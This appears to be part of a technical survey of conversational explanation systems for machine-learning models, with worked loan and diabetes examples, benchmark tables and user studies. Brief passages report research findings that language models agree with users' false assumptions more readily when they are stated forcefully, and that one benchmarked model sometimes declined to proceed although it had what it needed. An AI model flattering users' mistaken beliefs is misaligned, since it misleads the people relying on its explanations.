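Choosing automatically is still reasonable, since few loan officers could say whether they wanted a kernel width of 0.25 or 0.75. It seems harder to justify telling users so little about how the methods compared. In Slack and colleagues' sample conversation, a user asks for the two most important features and gets "glucose" and "pedigree function", with no mention of a method. The user couldn't tell if another method had put a different feature first, which would be a good reason to treat the ranking with care. Most of the practitioners Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how accurate an explanation was,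 and TalkToModel already has the rankings and totals it would need to warn them of a disagreement.

### Length, format and caveats

A fixed number of features covers more of the explanation in some cases than in others. Ana's top two features account for the entire gap between her and the average applicant. If she is compared with approved applicants, the top two account for 0.5 of the 0.65 gap, so a two-feature answer omits her debt without indicating that anything is missing. A system could instead list features until they cover, say, 90% of the gap. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, suggest a similar principle: explain as much of the variation as possible with as few features as possible. There is some evidence that longer explanations have drawbacks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment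 by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger.

The choice between text and charts may matter less. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for deciding which settings to try next, with 213 people. The explanations took the form of visual displays, rules or ordinary language. All three formats increased trust, with no significant difference between them. Scores on the questionnaire's scale for understanding and predictability did not improve as consistently, so the study is better evidence about trust than about comprehension.

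Text and charts can also be combined. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications on explanation interfaces up to December 2020 and recommend adding plain-language reasons to visual explanations. In one chess study they cite, which lasted several days, highlighted moves improved people's play only when text accompanied them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts alongside explanations written by a language model. In their comments, 62.5% reported better understanding, more trust or both, while 16.4% reported less trust, scepticism or no change in trust. However, the study asked participants directly whether the explanations had changed their understanding or trust, and laypeople in Feustel and colleagues' study liked generated explanations that experts considered wrong.

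Doubts about the model are a different kind of caveat from limits of the explanation. The designers in the 2020 interviews were reluctant to show accuracy figures or confidence scores, because users couldn't tell what to do with them. An *explanation scope*, the set of questions that an explanation can validly answer, is more concrete than these numbers. The officer can learn from Ana's attribution why she fell short of the average, but not how much more income she needed.

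In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, people rated the same local attribution as significantly less detailed when the system disclosed the attribution's scope than when it didn't. The disclosure probably made them notice what was missing. When the system also supplied complementary information, the ratings recovered and people found the explanation more useful than with the disclosure alone. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) similarly warns that disclosing limitations can reduce trust and engagement without deepening users' understanding of the model. But the lower rating may be more accurate if users had previously taken the attribution for a complete answer.

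### A short answer with details on request

Designers of data displays have long followed Ben Shneiderman's 1996 advice to show an overview first and provide details on demand. Explanations between people tend to work in a similar way, starting short and leaving the listener to ask for more. Tim Miller's review of social-science research found that people usually select one or two of an event's many causes and fit them to what the listener already believes.

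The corresponding interface pattern is *progressive disclosure*, in which the system first gives high-level information and lets the user request more in stages. Chromik and Butz describe a recommender with a "Why?" button that opens a simple bar chart, and a second button that opens a scatter plot comparing several recommendations. In a conversation, follow-up questions replace the buttons, but an empty text box lacks the buttons' visible cue that more information exists. TalkToModel partly makes up for this by ending some replies with an offer of more information, such as a closer look at the rules it has just listed.

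Springer and Whittaker based their case for progressive disclosure on two studies of the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate. Both versions used the same model, which added up word weights.

In the first study, 74 people wrote about emotional experiences with each version. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions.

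The second study, with 12 students, looked more closely at what went wrong. Some thought the program coloured too many words and wanted only the important ones. Several were puzzled that it treated "I" as slightly negative, though research has linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four thought the gauge contradicted the colours, and at least two of them had assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words. Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should begin with simplified feedback, so that users can form a rough idea of how it works, and offer more detail when users want it.

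The same studies contain evidence against this conclusion. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge wrongly said that it took the context of their writing into account, and the coloured words would have given them a chance to discover the mistake. One student who had believed in the ratio looked at the colours again and realised that a single word like "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. With only the gauge, the student could have kept the wrong theory indefinitely. Springer and Whittaker consider it a possible benefit that simple feedback hides errors, but a loan officer deciding whether to rely on a score needs to see those errors.

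A short first answer also works only if people ask for the rest. If most don't, the default determines what they learn. It's hard to estimate how many stop there. The second E-meter study had participants click the button "How was this rating calculated?" as part of the procedure, so it didn't measure how many would have clicked it unprompted.

The nearest evidence comes from Mindlin and colleagues, who let people question a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared the 15 people whose ability to predict the model improved most with 15 who improved little or not at all. Those who improved most asked more questions. They typically began with an overview of the most important features and then examined what happened when single features changed. The others more often went straight to single features and stopped sooner. This suggests that the system should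 show an overview first and then encourage people to explore further. However, the groups are small, and more motivated people may both ask more and learn more, regardless of the order of their questions.

Experiments on the first answer itself give mixed results:

- Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, found that people preferred detailed explanations to summaries, even though the detail took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, but people felt they learned more. According to the project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, 32 people took part, spread over four conditions. The explanations described the data behind a property recommender, not individual predictions.
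- *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Understanding did not differ significantly between unstructured explanations, structured ones that were always visible and structured ones that appeared adaptively. But people accepted more recommendations when structured explanations were always visible. A default can therefore change what people do without changing what they understand.
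- *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether they could solve a problem themselves before they judged a language model's answer. Those who knew the solution did well with just a summary of the model's reasoning. People who were unsure seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when a succinct explanation of where it came from accompanied it. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer combined the best performance with the least false trust.

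The third result may explain why a single rule about length is hard to find. A short explanation is enough for someone who can check it, but someone who can't gets only a short argument for whatever the model said. The study looked at answers to problems rather than predictions about applicants, so it needs to be repeated with scoring models. In their systematic review, *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) also point out that no single design suits everyone and that researchers still lack a precise common definition of a good explanation.

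The first reply can often be short and still keep a reader from drawing the wrong conclusion, because the details needed for that take up little space. The first reply about Ana could be: "Compared with the average applicant, her income counted 0.2 against her and her short time in the job 0.1. Her debt made no difference. You can also ask what would have got her approved." An officer who reads only this knows whom Ana was compared with, that the list is complete and that the figures don't show what would have got her approved. If the attribution methods disagreed about which feature came first, the reply would need one more sentence to say so.

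## How does the system interpret a follow-up question?

Users usually say what their first question is about but often leave this out of a follow-up, so the system has to restore the missing part before it can compute anything. In "What about them?", the pronoun takes its meaning from an earlier sentence (*anaphora*). In "And if her debt were lower?", the user leaves out the request itself, which is for a new prediction (*ellipsis*). A correction such as "No, the other applicant" replaces one part of the last request and keeps the rest. A change of topic keeps little or nothing of the last request, and the user may not signal the change.

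People can ask a follow-up question in very few words. In a study described below, Berman and Howes (2026), in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, recorded pairs of people discussing a model's predictions about the personality of one of them. One participant typed "Why do you think I'm a very aggreeable person?" and then only "* disagreeable". The second message changes "agreeable" to "disagreeable" and keeps the rest of the question.

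### Five turns about Ana and four other applicants

Suppose the loan officer is reviewing five applications, all scored with the lender's formula:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 | Refused |
| Ben | 45 | 5 | 4 | 0.95 | Approved |
| Carla | 48 | 12 | 6 | 0.90 | Approved |
| Dev | 44 | 8 | 2 | 0.74 | Refused |
| Eva | 60 | 5 | 3 | 1.20 | Approved |

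The officer asks five questions. The middle columns show the dialogue state after each one.

| Turn | Question | Applicants | Request | Assumed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Why did we refuse Ana?" | Ana | Attribution, compared with the average applicant | None | Income −0.2, years in job −0.1, debt 0 |
| 2 | "How many people earning under 50 did we approve?" | Income under 50: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev | Number approved | None | 2 of 4 |
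| 3 | "And with a debt under 10?" | Income under 50 and debt under 10: Ben, Dev | Number approved | None | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | "What if they earned 5 more?" | Ben, Dev | Number approved | Income + 5 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | "No, I meant Ana." | Ana | Decision | Income + 5 | 0.7, still refused |

Turn 2 changes the topic, so the system drops both Ana and the attribution. Turn 3 contains only a condition, so the system carries over the request to count approvals. In turn 4, "they" means the group from turn 3. The correction in turn 5 replaces that group with Ana but keeps the extra income.

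The table adds turn 3's new condition to the old one, but the officer could equally have meant everyone with a debt under 10, whatever they earn. That group also includes Eva, so the answer would be 2 of 3. The officer's wording fits both readings, whereas "And of those, how many with a debt under 10?" would fit only the first. A wrong choice would also carry over into turn 4, which would cover three people under the second reading instead of two.

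Hypothetical changes are ambiguous in the same way. If the officer follows turn 5 with "And if she had no debt?", the system could keep Ana's raised income, which gives a score of 1.0, or return to her real income, which gives 0.9. The system also has to apply steps in the right order. In turn 4, it has to select the group before it raises anyone's income. If it first raised Ben's income to 50 and then looked for people earning under 50, it would leave him out and report 1 approval out of 1.

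If the dialogue state holds only the latest topic, the officer can't easily return to an earlier one. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a question-answering system that keeps its state as a stack. The system puts a side question on top of the interrupted one, deals with the side question, and then resumes the earlier one. With such a stack, the officer could type "Back to her" after turn 4 to return to the attribution for Ana.

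### How TalkToModel looks up earlier turns

The language model that translates questions for TalkToModel reads only the latest sentence. Slack and colleagues therefore added two operations to the query language. *Previous filter* fetches the last condition used to select a group, and *previous operation* fetches the last request that was not a filter. When a question refers to an earlier group as "they", the language model only has to recognise the reference, and a program then finds the group.

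Written loosely in this language, turns 2 to 4 would be:

- Turn 2: `filter income less than 50 and predict`
- Turn 3: `previous filter and filter debt less than 10 and previous operation`
- Turn 4: `previous filter and change income increase 5 and previous operation`

To answer turn 4, the program looks for the last filter and finds the one in turn 3. That filter contains a look-up, so the program runs the same operation again and reaches turn 2. It now has both conditions, an income under 50 and a debt under 10. This repeated look-up is what Slack and colleagues mean by calling the operations recursive. The two readings of turn 3 differ only in whether it includes `previous filter`. Without that operation, the search would have stopped at turn 3 and the group would have been everyone with a debt under 10.

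Slack and colleagues chose explicit operations over a learned representation of the conversation because they consider explicit operations more dependable. The same query after the same conversation always selects the same people. But the look-ups retrieve only filters and operations, and follow-ups also refer to other things.

In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from the diabetes data. A user asks what TalkToModel would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then types, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and changed its prediction from no diabetes to diabetes. Slack and colleagues list no operation that retrieves the last feature mentioned, but the grammar requires a feature name for every change, so the language model probably had to guess which feature "it" meant.

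InterroLang, Feldhus and colleagues' version of TalkToModel for text classifiers, uses a simpler rule. It stores the earlier operations and case numbers, and takes "it" or "this sample" to mean the last case. This suits conversations about one text at a time, but the rule would fail for "What if it were 45?", where "it" is Ana's income.

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* (Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a dialogue grammar, which sets the kinds of move each side can make and how they fit together. In its sample dialogue about a program that classifies beers, the user asks, "But why is it not Porter?" and the system answers that the beer would be a porter if its colour were brown. The user then asks for another explanation. To reply, the system needs a record that the last explanation was about porter, not stout, which came up earlier,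 and that it has already given the answer about colour alone. It gives a second explanation for porter, based on colour and strength. Participants in the paper's user study often asked for alternatives, so a conversational explainer needs to keep track of its own answers as well as the user's questions.

### Sending the conversation to a language model

Systems that use function calling can leave interpretation to a general-purpose language model, which reads the earlier conversation along with the new question. In Krjutškov and colleagues' example for the Explainability Assistant, the user types "Show id 38" and then asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The question contains no case number, but the correct response is two function calls, one for a prediction and one for counterfactuals, both with `id=38`.

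In the heart-disease version that Barbu and colleagues tested, the server keeps no lasting record of the conversation, so the language model must reconstruct the dialogue state at each turn from the user's earlier questions and the function calls they led to. The model can handle wordings the designers didn't foresee, but it may reconstruct the state differently from one turn to the next.

Because the language model never receives any results, it can't interpret some follow-ups. Suppose the officer sees income at the top of Ana's attribution table and types, "What if that were 45?" The language model has a record of requesting an attribution for Ana, but no record that income came first.

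Nguyen and colleagues' system, SimXAI, does send results to the language model. It uses a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and eleven functions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a function.
2. Take its arguments from the question and the conversation.
3. Search the conversation again for any argument that is still missing.
4. Ask the user for whatever the search didn't find.

When the researchers gave SimXAI the conversation about glucose, it set glucose to 105 and left body mass index unchanged. It also handled requests that two older systems had failed to answer. InterroLang had replied that changing a prediction was probably outside its expertise, and XAgent had responded to a bare "Why?" by asking which of several questions the user meant. Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples because the older systems failed on them, so the examples don't show how often such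 failures occur.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI on questions that came with a conversation. They report that it chose the right function for 88% of 26 questions in short dialogues, and for 92.5% of 40 questions and 96% of 31 questions in longer ones. These scores count only the choice of function, so running the right function on the wrong patient would still count as correct. The researchers also judged that 91% to 95% of replies to context-dependent questions used the earlier conversation coherently.

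Thirty laypeople then used two versions of TalkToModel on the diabetes data, the original and one in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same predictive model and explanation methods. Of the questions they felt able to answer, participants got 59.0% right with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the original 3.13 and the SimXAI version 4.37 for keeping track of the conversation.

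It's hard to tell how much of this gain comes from follow-ups. The researchers included questions that required several turns, but SimXAI also took over interpreting first questions and wording answers. In Slack and colleagues' study, healthcare workers using the original TalkToModel correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed. Those questions may have depended less on earlier turns, but the participants were also different.

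### When to carry a patient forward

Barbu and colleagues' benchmark sorts 343 conversational turns into ten scenarios. The scenarios in the first four rows of the table test how a language model uses the earlier conversation. In the fifth, the user leaves out something essential that the conversation doesn't contain either. Gemma 4 comes in two versions, a "dense" one and a Mixture of Experts, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

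| Scenario | Turns | Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts | Gemma 4 dense | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument carried over from earlier | 38 | 71.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 60.5–73.7% |
| Switch to another patient, or correction | 38 | 89.5% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 73.7–94.7% |
| Irrelevant earlier conversation | 14 | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Conflicting context | 15 | 86.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 40.0–60.0% |
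| Essential argument missing | 34 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 82.4% | 50.0–64.7% |
| Direct single question | 98 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 70.4–88.8% |
| Paraphrase or alternative name | 33 | 84.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 75.8–90.9% |
| Several functions needed | 25 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 84.0–92.0% |
| No function needed | 23 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 82.6% | 91.3–100% |
| Unsupported request | 25 | 92.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 64.0–76.0% |

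Gemma 4 dense and Gemini usually apply a follow-up question to the likeliest patient from the earlier conversation. They score 94.7% when that patient is the right one, but they usually did the same in the conflicting-context turns, where the request doesn't fit the earlier conversation and the correct response is to point out the problem instead of running a function. The Mixture of Experts version of Gemma 4 is more cautious. It handled most of the conflicts correctly, but it sometimes didn't go ahead even though the conversation already contained what it needed.

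This difference doesn't show in the overall scores, where the two Gemma versions are within half a percentage point of each other. The totals are also close on the 53 carry-over and conflict turns combined, with 40 correct for the Mixture of Experts, 39 for the dense version and 38 for Gemini. The models' relative performance in a clinic would depend on how often each situation arises there, which the benchmark can't show because the researchers chose how many turns of each kind to include. There are also only 15 conflict turns, so a single answer changes a model's score on them by almost 7 percentage points.

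One reason to prefer the more cautious model is that an unnecessary question does less harm than an explanation of the wrong patient. Barbu and colleagues recommend the Mixture of Experts version as the default, but they used Gemini in their user study because it was more stable and easier to integrate, even though it was the weakest of the six models on conflicts.

When no patient has come up, some models silently substitute patient 0 or 1, as described earlier, though neither Gemma version did so. A check for missing arguments, like the one in SimXAI's procedure, wouldn't catch this because the model has supplied a valid patient number. A better safeguard would be a program that rejects any patient number that comes neither from the user nor from an earlier call or result.

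### Showing the user how the system read the question

No system will interpret every follow-up correctly, so users need a way to notice mistakes. The usual method is to *echo* the request, or restate it as the system understood it. TalkToModel's templates restate the query that the system actually ran. In the glucose example, the reply stated that glucose was 50 and body mass index was 105. A user who read it could see what had gone wrong, even though the prediction looked normal. A lost filter is harder to spot because the user has to notice that a condition is missing.

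Barbu and colleagues expect users of the Explainability Assistant to spot a misreading in the displayed function call or the accompanying sentence, and then rephrase the question. But the language model writes the call and the sentence separately, so they might not match. The sentence might refer to Ana, who is applicant 17, while the call contains `applicant_id=18`. The call determines the result, but most loan officers would probably read only the sentence.

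In SimXAI, the language model writes the whole reply after it receives the function's output. The reply reads more naturally this way, but what it repeats back to the user may be wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, between 6% and 9% of replies contained something that the function's output didn't fully support.

An echo is safest when a program fills it in from the arguments it used, in words the user would recognise. After turn 3, it could be: "Of the applicants earning under 50 with a debt under 10, we approved 1 of 2." An officer who meant everyone with a low debt can answer, "No, whatever they earn." Corrections like this seem to be among the easier follow-ups to handle, perhaps because they state what should change. The three leading models in the benchmark handled 89% to 97% of switches and corrections properly. An echo only helps if the officer reads it, and when two interpretations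 are equally likely, the system may do better to ask before answering.

### Questions that assume something false

Dev owes 8, which is 2 less than the average applicant, so his debt raised his score by 0.06 relative to the average. Suppose the officer asks, "Why did Dev's debt count against him?" The question takes for granted that his debt lowered his score, which is a false *presupposition*. A helpful reply would correct this first: "It didn't. Compared with the average applicant, his debt raised his score by 0.06. His income and his short time in the job lowered it by 0.22."

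Such questions are a particular problem for conversational explainers, because users can build any assumption into a typed question, while a menu offers only questions its designers prepared. Berman and Howes studied how people deal with such questions in an experiment where 74 people took part in 35 dialogues. One person in each pair had rated ten pieces of music, and a model estimated that person's personality from the ratings. The other person saw the estimates, with charts of how the model had reached them, and had to explain them in a text chat.

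One participant, whose neuroticism score was below the median, asked why they were neurotic. The explainer answered, "no, minus 1.2", and the participant concluded that the model had predicted the opposite. Another participant claimed to listen to a lot of heavy metal and asked whether loud, fast music was correlated with the score. The explainer pointed out that, according to the ratings, the participant preferred slower and quieter music.

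Only 13 of the dialogues discussed the reasons for a prediction, and many participants came from a university. Berman and Howes regard the examples as evidence that people make such corrections, not as a measure of how often they do. The human explainers weren't always reliable. One misread a chart and told a participant that their low openness score came from not liking loud, energetic music, although the model had inferred that they liked it.

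Existing systems seldom correct a user's false assumptions. Berman and Howes cite the review by Mindlin and colleagues, in which none of the 15 systems could identify and correct one, and a later comparison in which one of three could. Newer systems built on large language models may do better.

Part of the difficulty is translating the question into a computation. The system may turn both "Why did Dev's debt count against him?" and "What affected Dev's score?" into a request for Dev's attribution. This drops the words "against him", which contain an assumption the system should check. A template would then show +0.06 for debt without comment, and the officer would have to notice from the plus sign that debt helped Dev. A language model writing the reply could correct the officer, but it could also accept the assumption and explain why lenders dislike debt.

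Designers could preserve the assumption in a question by passing it to a function as an argument. One of SimXAI's functions takes a case and a prediction as arguments and explains why the model made that prediction. If the officer asked why the lender had approved Ana, a program could compare "approved" with the actual decision before explaining it. A similar argument for the direction of a feature's effect would let the program catch the mistake about Dev. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) sets out formal rules for a dialogue system, which include signalling violated presuppositions. The design in Berman's work with Howes relies on the component that reads the question to identify what it presupposes.

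*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models struggled to detect and refute false presuppositions, even after training for the task. In one cited study of health questions, models agreed with false claims more often when users stated them more strongly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) shows that methods for catching false presuppositions can also make answers to ordinary questions worse, because their fact-checking step tends to reject any assumption it can't prove, while most questions people ask rest on true assumptions.

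Both papers concern general knowledge, where the facts may be hard to find. A conversational explainer can check many assumptions more easily, by running the model, but it has to use the right comparison. Ana's debt, for example, counts against her only when she is compared with approved applicants. An officer who had just seen that comparison would be right to ask why her debt counted against her, and a system that checked this assumption against the average would wrongly correct the officer.

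If a question seems to assume something false, it may also mean that the system has misinterpreted a pronoun. If the officer has been discussing Ana and Eva and asks, "Why did we refuse her?", only Ana fits, because the lender approved Eva. If the system took "her" to mean Eva, it should look for another applicant who fits before telling the officer that there was no refusal.

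## How do users move from a summary to the details?

A loan officer who knows which features matter most across all applicants may next ask about the people the lender approved, then pick out one of them, then try to find out what would change that person's score. All of these steps are called drill-down, but the system has to do something different for each:

| Move | Example | What the system does |
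|---|---|---|
| From all cases to a subgroup | "And among the people we approved?" | Computes the same summary for fewer cases |
| From a subgroup to one case | "Show me Carla." | Explains a single prediction |
| From an attribution to a response curve or counterfactual | "What if her debt were lower?" | Runs the model on altered inputs |
| From an explanation to how it was made | "Compared with whom?" | Looks up the method, comparison group and settings |

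A user who types only "Tell me more" could be asking for any kind of detail. In Slack and colleagues' user study, the few requests that TalkToModel could not resolve were generally this vague, such as "more description".

### Clarify, verify or substitute

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to offer the user a choice of follow-ups. Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, propose an Intent Fulfilment Framework, in which designers choose a recommended explanation for each question and decide in advance how other explanations relate to it. After seeing the recommended explanation, the user can ask for one of three things:

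- *Clarification* (the framework's term is "complement") adds what the first explanation lacks. Ana might get a written commentary on her attribution chart, or a second counterfactual with different changes.
- *Verification* ("validation") checks the first explanation against another, for example an attribution computed by a different algorithm.
- *Substitution* ("replacement") offers a different explanation, such as a comparison with similar past applicants in place of the attribution.

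In the framework's sample dialogue, a rejected loan applicant receives a counterfactual and checks it against the most similar past case before acting on it. A similar applicant who got the loan is some evidence that the suggested change would work, but a what-if query would test the change directly. Comparing two attribution methods is an even weaker check, because both can be wrong about the same case.

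Wijekoon and colleagues tested the follow-ups with 54 people playing loan applicants. For each question, 25 received only the recommended explanation, while 29 could also follow up. The follow-up group reported greater satisfaction and spent about 18 minutes on the conversation, compared with less than 13 in the other group. Ten people in the follow-up group asked questions for only two of the three available purposes (such as understanding the decision or changing it), compared with two in the other group. The researchers think the follow-ups had already met these people's needs, though they may also have lost patience with the longer conversation.

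It's unclear how much of the difference in satisfaction came from the follow-ups. The system also automatically gave the follow-up group a written commentary on every explanation, and several people in the other group complained that they had no such commentary. The researchers compared raw numbers of favourable answers, which gives an advantage to the group with four more people. They did not test whether anyone understood the explanations better.

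### A ranking can change at every level

The ranking of features can change when a user moves from all cases to a subgroup, and again from the subgroup to one of its members, although users often expect the details to fill in the summary. The ranking changes in this way for the five applicants from the previous section. The table gives the average size of each feature's attribution, ignoring its sign. Each applicant is compared with the lender's average applicant.

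| Cases | Income | Debt | Years in job | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applicants | 0.132 | 0.084 | 0.070 | Income |
| The three approved (Ben, Carla, Eva) | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.050 | Debt |
| Carla | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.100 | Years in job |

All three rankings are correct, and all come from the lender's one formula. Debt comes first among the approved applicants because Ben and Eva owe much less than average. Carla's income and debt are both close to average, so her six years in the job affect her score most. An officer who had seen only the top row might tell Carla that her income mattered most, although it mattered least.

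In TalkToModel's sample conversation about diabetes, body mass index has an average importance rank of 2.86 out of 8 features for patients over 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.685 to 3.035. The narrow interval means that the average is fairly certain, but body mass index could still rank first or last for some patients. Users could easily misread the summary as saying that it ranks about third for every patient.

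The discrepancy can be larger when features interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the lender adopted a new formula in which each extra thousand of debt lowered a tenant's score by 0.03 and raised a homeowner's by 0.03. With equal numbers of tenants and homeowners, the average of everyone's response curves for debt would be flat. An officer would conclude that debt had no effect, even though it changed every applicant's score. *REPID* (2022) calls this problem *aggregation bias*.

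*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) examined data on school students in which absences had almost no importance overall. But in one subgroup, defined mainly by whether the students' parents lived together and whether the family lived in a rural area, absences had a strong negative association with performance. A user who began with the global ranking would have had little reason to ask about absences.

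Software can look for such splits before the user does. *REPID* uses a decision tree to divide the cases into groups within which a feature has a more uniform effect, and draws one curve per group. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) applies the same idea to several kinds of feature-effect plot. In one of its examples, the effect of the hour of the day depends on whether it is a working day. The software package described in *Effector* (2024) calculates a heterogeneity score, which measures how much the effects in individual cases differ from the average curve, and uses it to determine whether a split is worthwhile. A conversational explainer could use such a score to add a sentence to its summary: "Debt has little effect on average, but it lowers tenants' scores and raises homeowners'."

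Users may also be better off stopping at these *regional* explanations than continuing to a single case. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested LIME and a local method based on Shapley values, the game-theory quantity behind SHAP, on models where the researchers knew which features mattered for each case. Both methods could fail even when the features were independent and the calculations had no estimation error. The paper's alternative groups similar regions of the data and measures how much the model's error grows without a given feature. This provides less detail about the individual case but a more stable answer.

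### Filters leave few cases

Each filter a user adds in a conversation can remove most of the remaining cases. If a lender has 1,000 past applicants and each filter keeps 30% of those remaining, the first leaves 300, the second 90, the third 27 and the fourth about 8. The user types only a few words each time and may not notice how small the group has become.

Later in the diabetes conversation, the user asks which types of patients over 30 the model typically gets wrong. TalkToModel trains a shallow decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions, and reports the branches as rules. The last column below adds a 95% interval for each error rate, showing which underlying rates are compatible with the count. The intervals are calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard and rather cautious.

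| Rule | Errors | Error rate in the reply | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index above 26.95, glucose up to 125, and a limit on the pedigree function | 33 of 53 | 62.3% | 48–75% |
| Body mass index above 26.95, glucose above 125, age above 57.5 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 24–91% |
| Body mass index up to 26.95, glucose above 180.5 | 2 of 2 | 100.0% | 16–100% |

The rule with the highest error rate has the least evidence behind it. Only two patients fit the rule, and the model was wrong about both, which gives an error rate of 100%. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the square root of 0.025, or about 16%, because a model with that error rate would get both patients wrong 2.5% of the time. The 100% figure is exact for these two patients but nearly worthless as a prediction about the next patient who fits the rule.

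TalkToModel prints the number of patients, which many summaries omit. It gives no interval for the error rates, although it gave one for the rank of body mass index earlier in the same conversation.

Even the intervals in the table understate the uncertainty, because they are valid only if somebody chose the rule before looking at the errors, and the decision tree searched for places where errors were concentrated. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of patients, whatever their characteristics. It will be wrong about both members of a given pair 9% of the time, but the chance that this happens in at least one of 20 separate pairs is 85%.

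Official statisticians have rules for reporting percentages from small groups. According to a presentation published by the FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods, the National Center for Health Statistics suppresses a percentage based on fewer than 30 cases. A statistician reviews the figure before publication if the event happened to nobody or to everybody. Two of TalkToModel's three rules would fail the 30-case test. In *Health, United States*, the CDC, the country's public health agency, replaces unreliable percentages with an asterisk, based on checks that include the sample size and the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

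A conversational explainer does not have to suppress the result, because a doctor looking for faults in a model may want to see those two patients. But it should replace the percentage with the count, the interval, the error rate of the larger group and how the rule was found. For example, it could say, "The model was wrong about both patients who fit this rule. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate (95% interval: 16% to 100%), and the rule was found by searching for errors, so the pattern may be due to chance." It would then give the error rate for all patients over 30 and offer to show the two records.

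The more groups a user checks over a long conversation, the more will look unusual by chance. *Divisi* (2025) describes a tool built for this kind of repeated search. In its main example, users look for groups in which an income-prediction model's error rate is higher than its overall rate of 11.5%. The usual statistical corrections are awkward here because they require the full set of tests, or at least their number, and nobody knows in advance how many questions a user will ask. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) recommends *α-investing* for interactive use. The system starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each discovery, so testing can continue for as long as the user does.

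Moving back up from the details to a broader group also helps. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier research in which models did badly on an automatically discovered group but often did not do badly on everyone who fit the group's description. After reading the rule about two patients, the doctor could ask for the error rate among everyone with glucose above 180.5. If that rate is ordinary, high glucose alone is probably not the problem.

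### An attribution doesn't show what a change would do

Even with enough data, a user can read more into an explanation than it contains. Dev would get the loan if he reduced his debt from 8 to 6, which would raise his score from 0.74 to 0.80. But his debt is already below average, so its attribution is +0.06, and the officer might conclude that it is helping him and that he should leave it alone. Ana's debt has an attribution of zero, yet she too would be approved if she reduced it to about 3.3. An attribution compares an applicant's current debt with someone else's. It doesn't measure the effect of changing that applicant's debt, which is what the officer wants to know.

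For the lender's formula, a careful reader could work out the effect of each extra thousand of debt from the contribution debt makes to the score. Dev owes 2 thousand less than average, which raises his score by 0.06, so each extra thousand must lower it by 0.03. This doesn't work for Ana because her debt is exactly average, so both her difference from the average and its contribution are zero.

With more complicated models, the calculation fails altogether. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is just a sum of separate terms for each feature, each feature's attribution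 depends only on its own term.

Suppose a model uses only income and gives Ana a score of 0.6, while the average score across applicants is 0.9. Completeness requires an attribution of −0.3 for her income. The attribution would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered her score, because one can alter the model near Ana's income without changing her score, then adjust it elsewhere to keep the average at 0.9.

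The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any rule that uses only a feature's attribution to guess whether raising the feature would raise the prediction. If the rule correctly answers yes with a probability of at least *p* for every model where raising the feature would raise the prediction, there are models where it would not, and for which the rule correctly answers no with a probability of at most 1 − *p*. A coin weighted to give "yes" with probability *p* does equally well. The result requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, and background data that include values some distance from the case being explained.

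The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They raised and lowered individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution predicted which change increased the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, could do better on the simpler tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The tests used only the attribution's sign and size, so someone who also knows how the case differs from the average might guess better.

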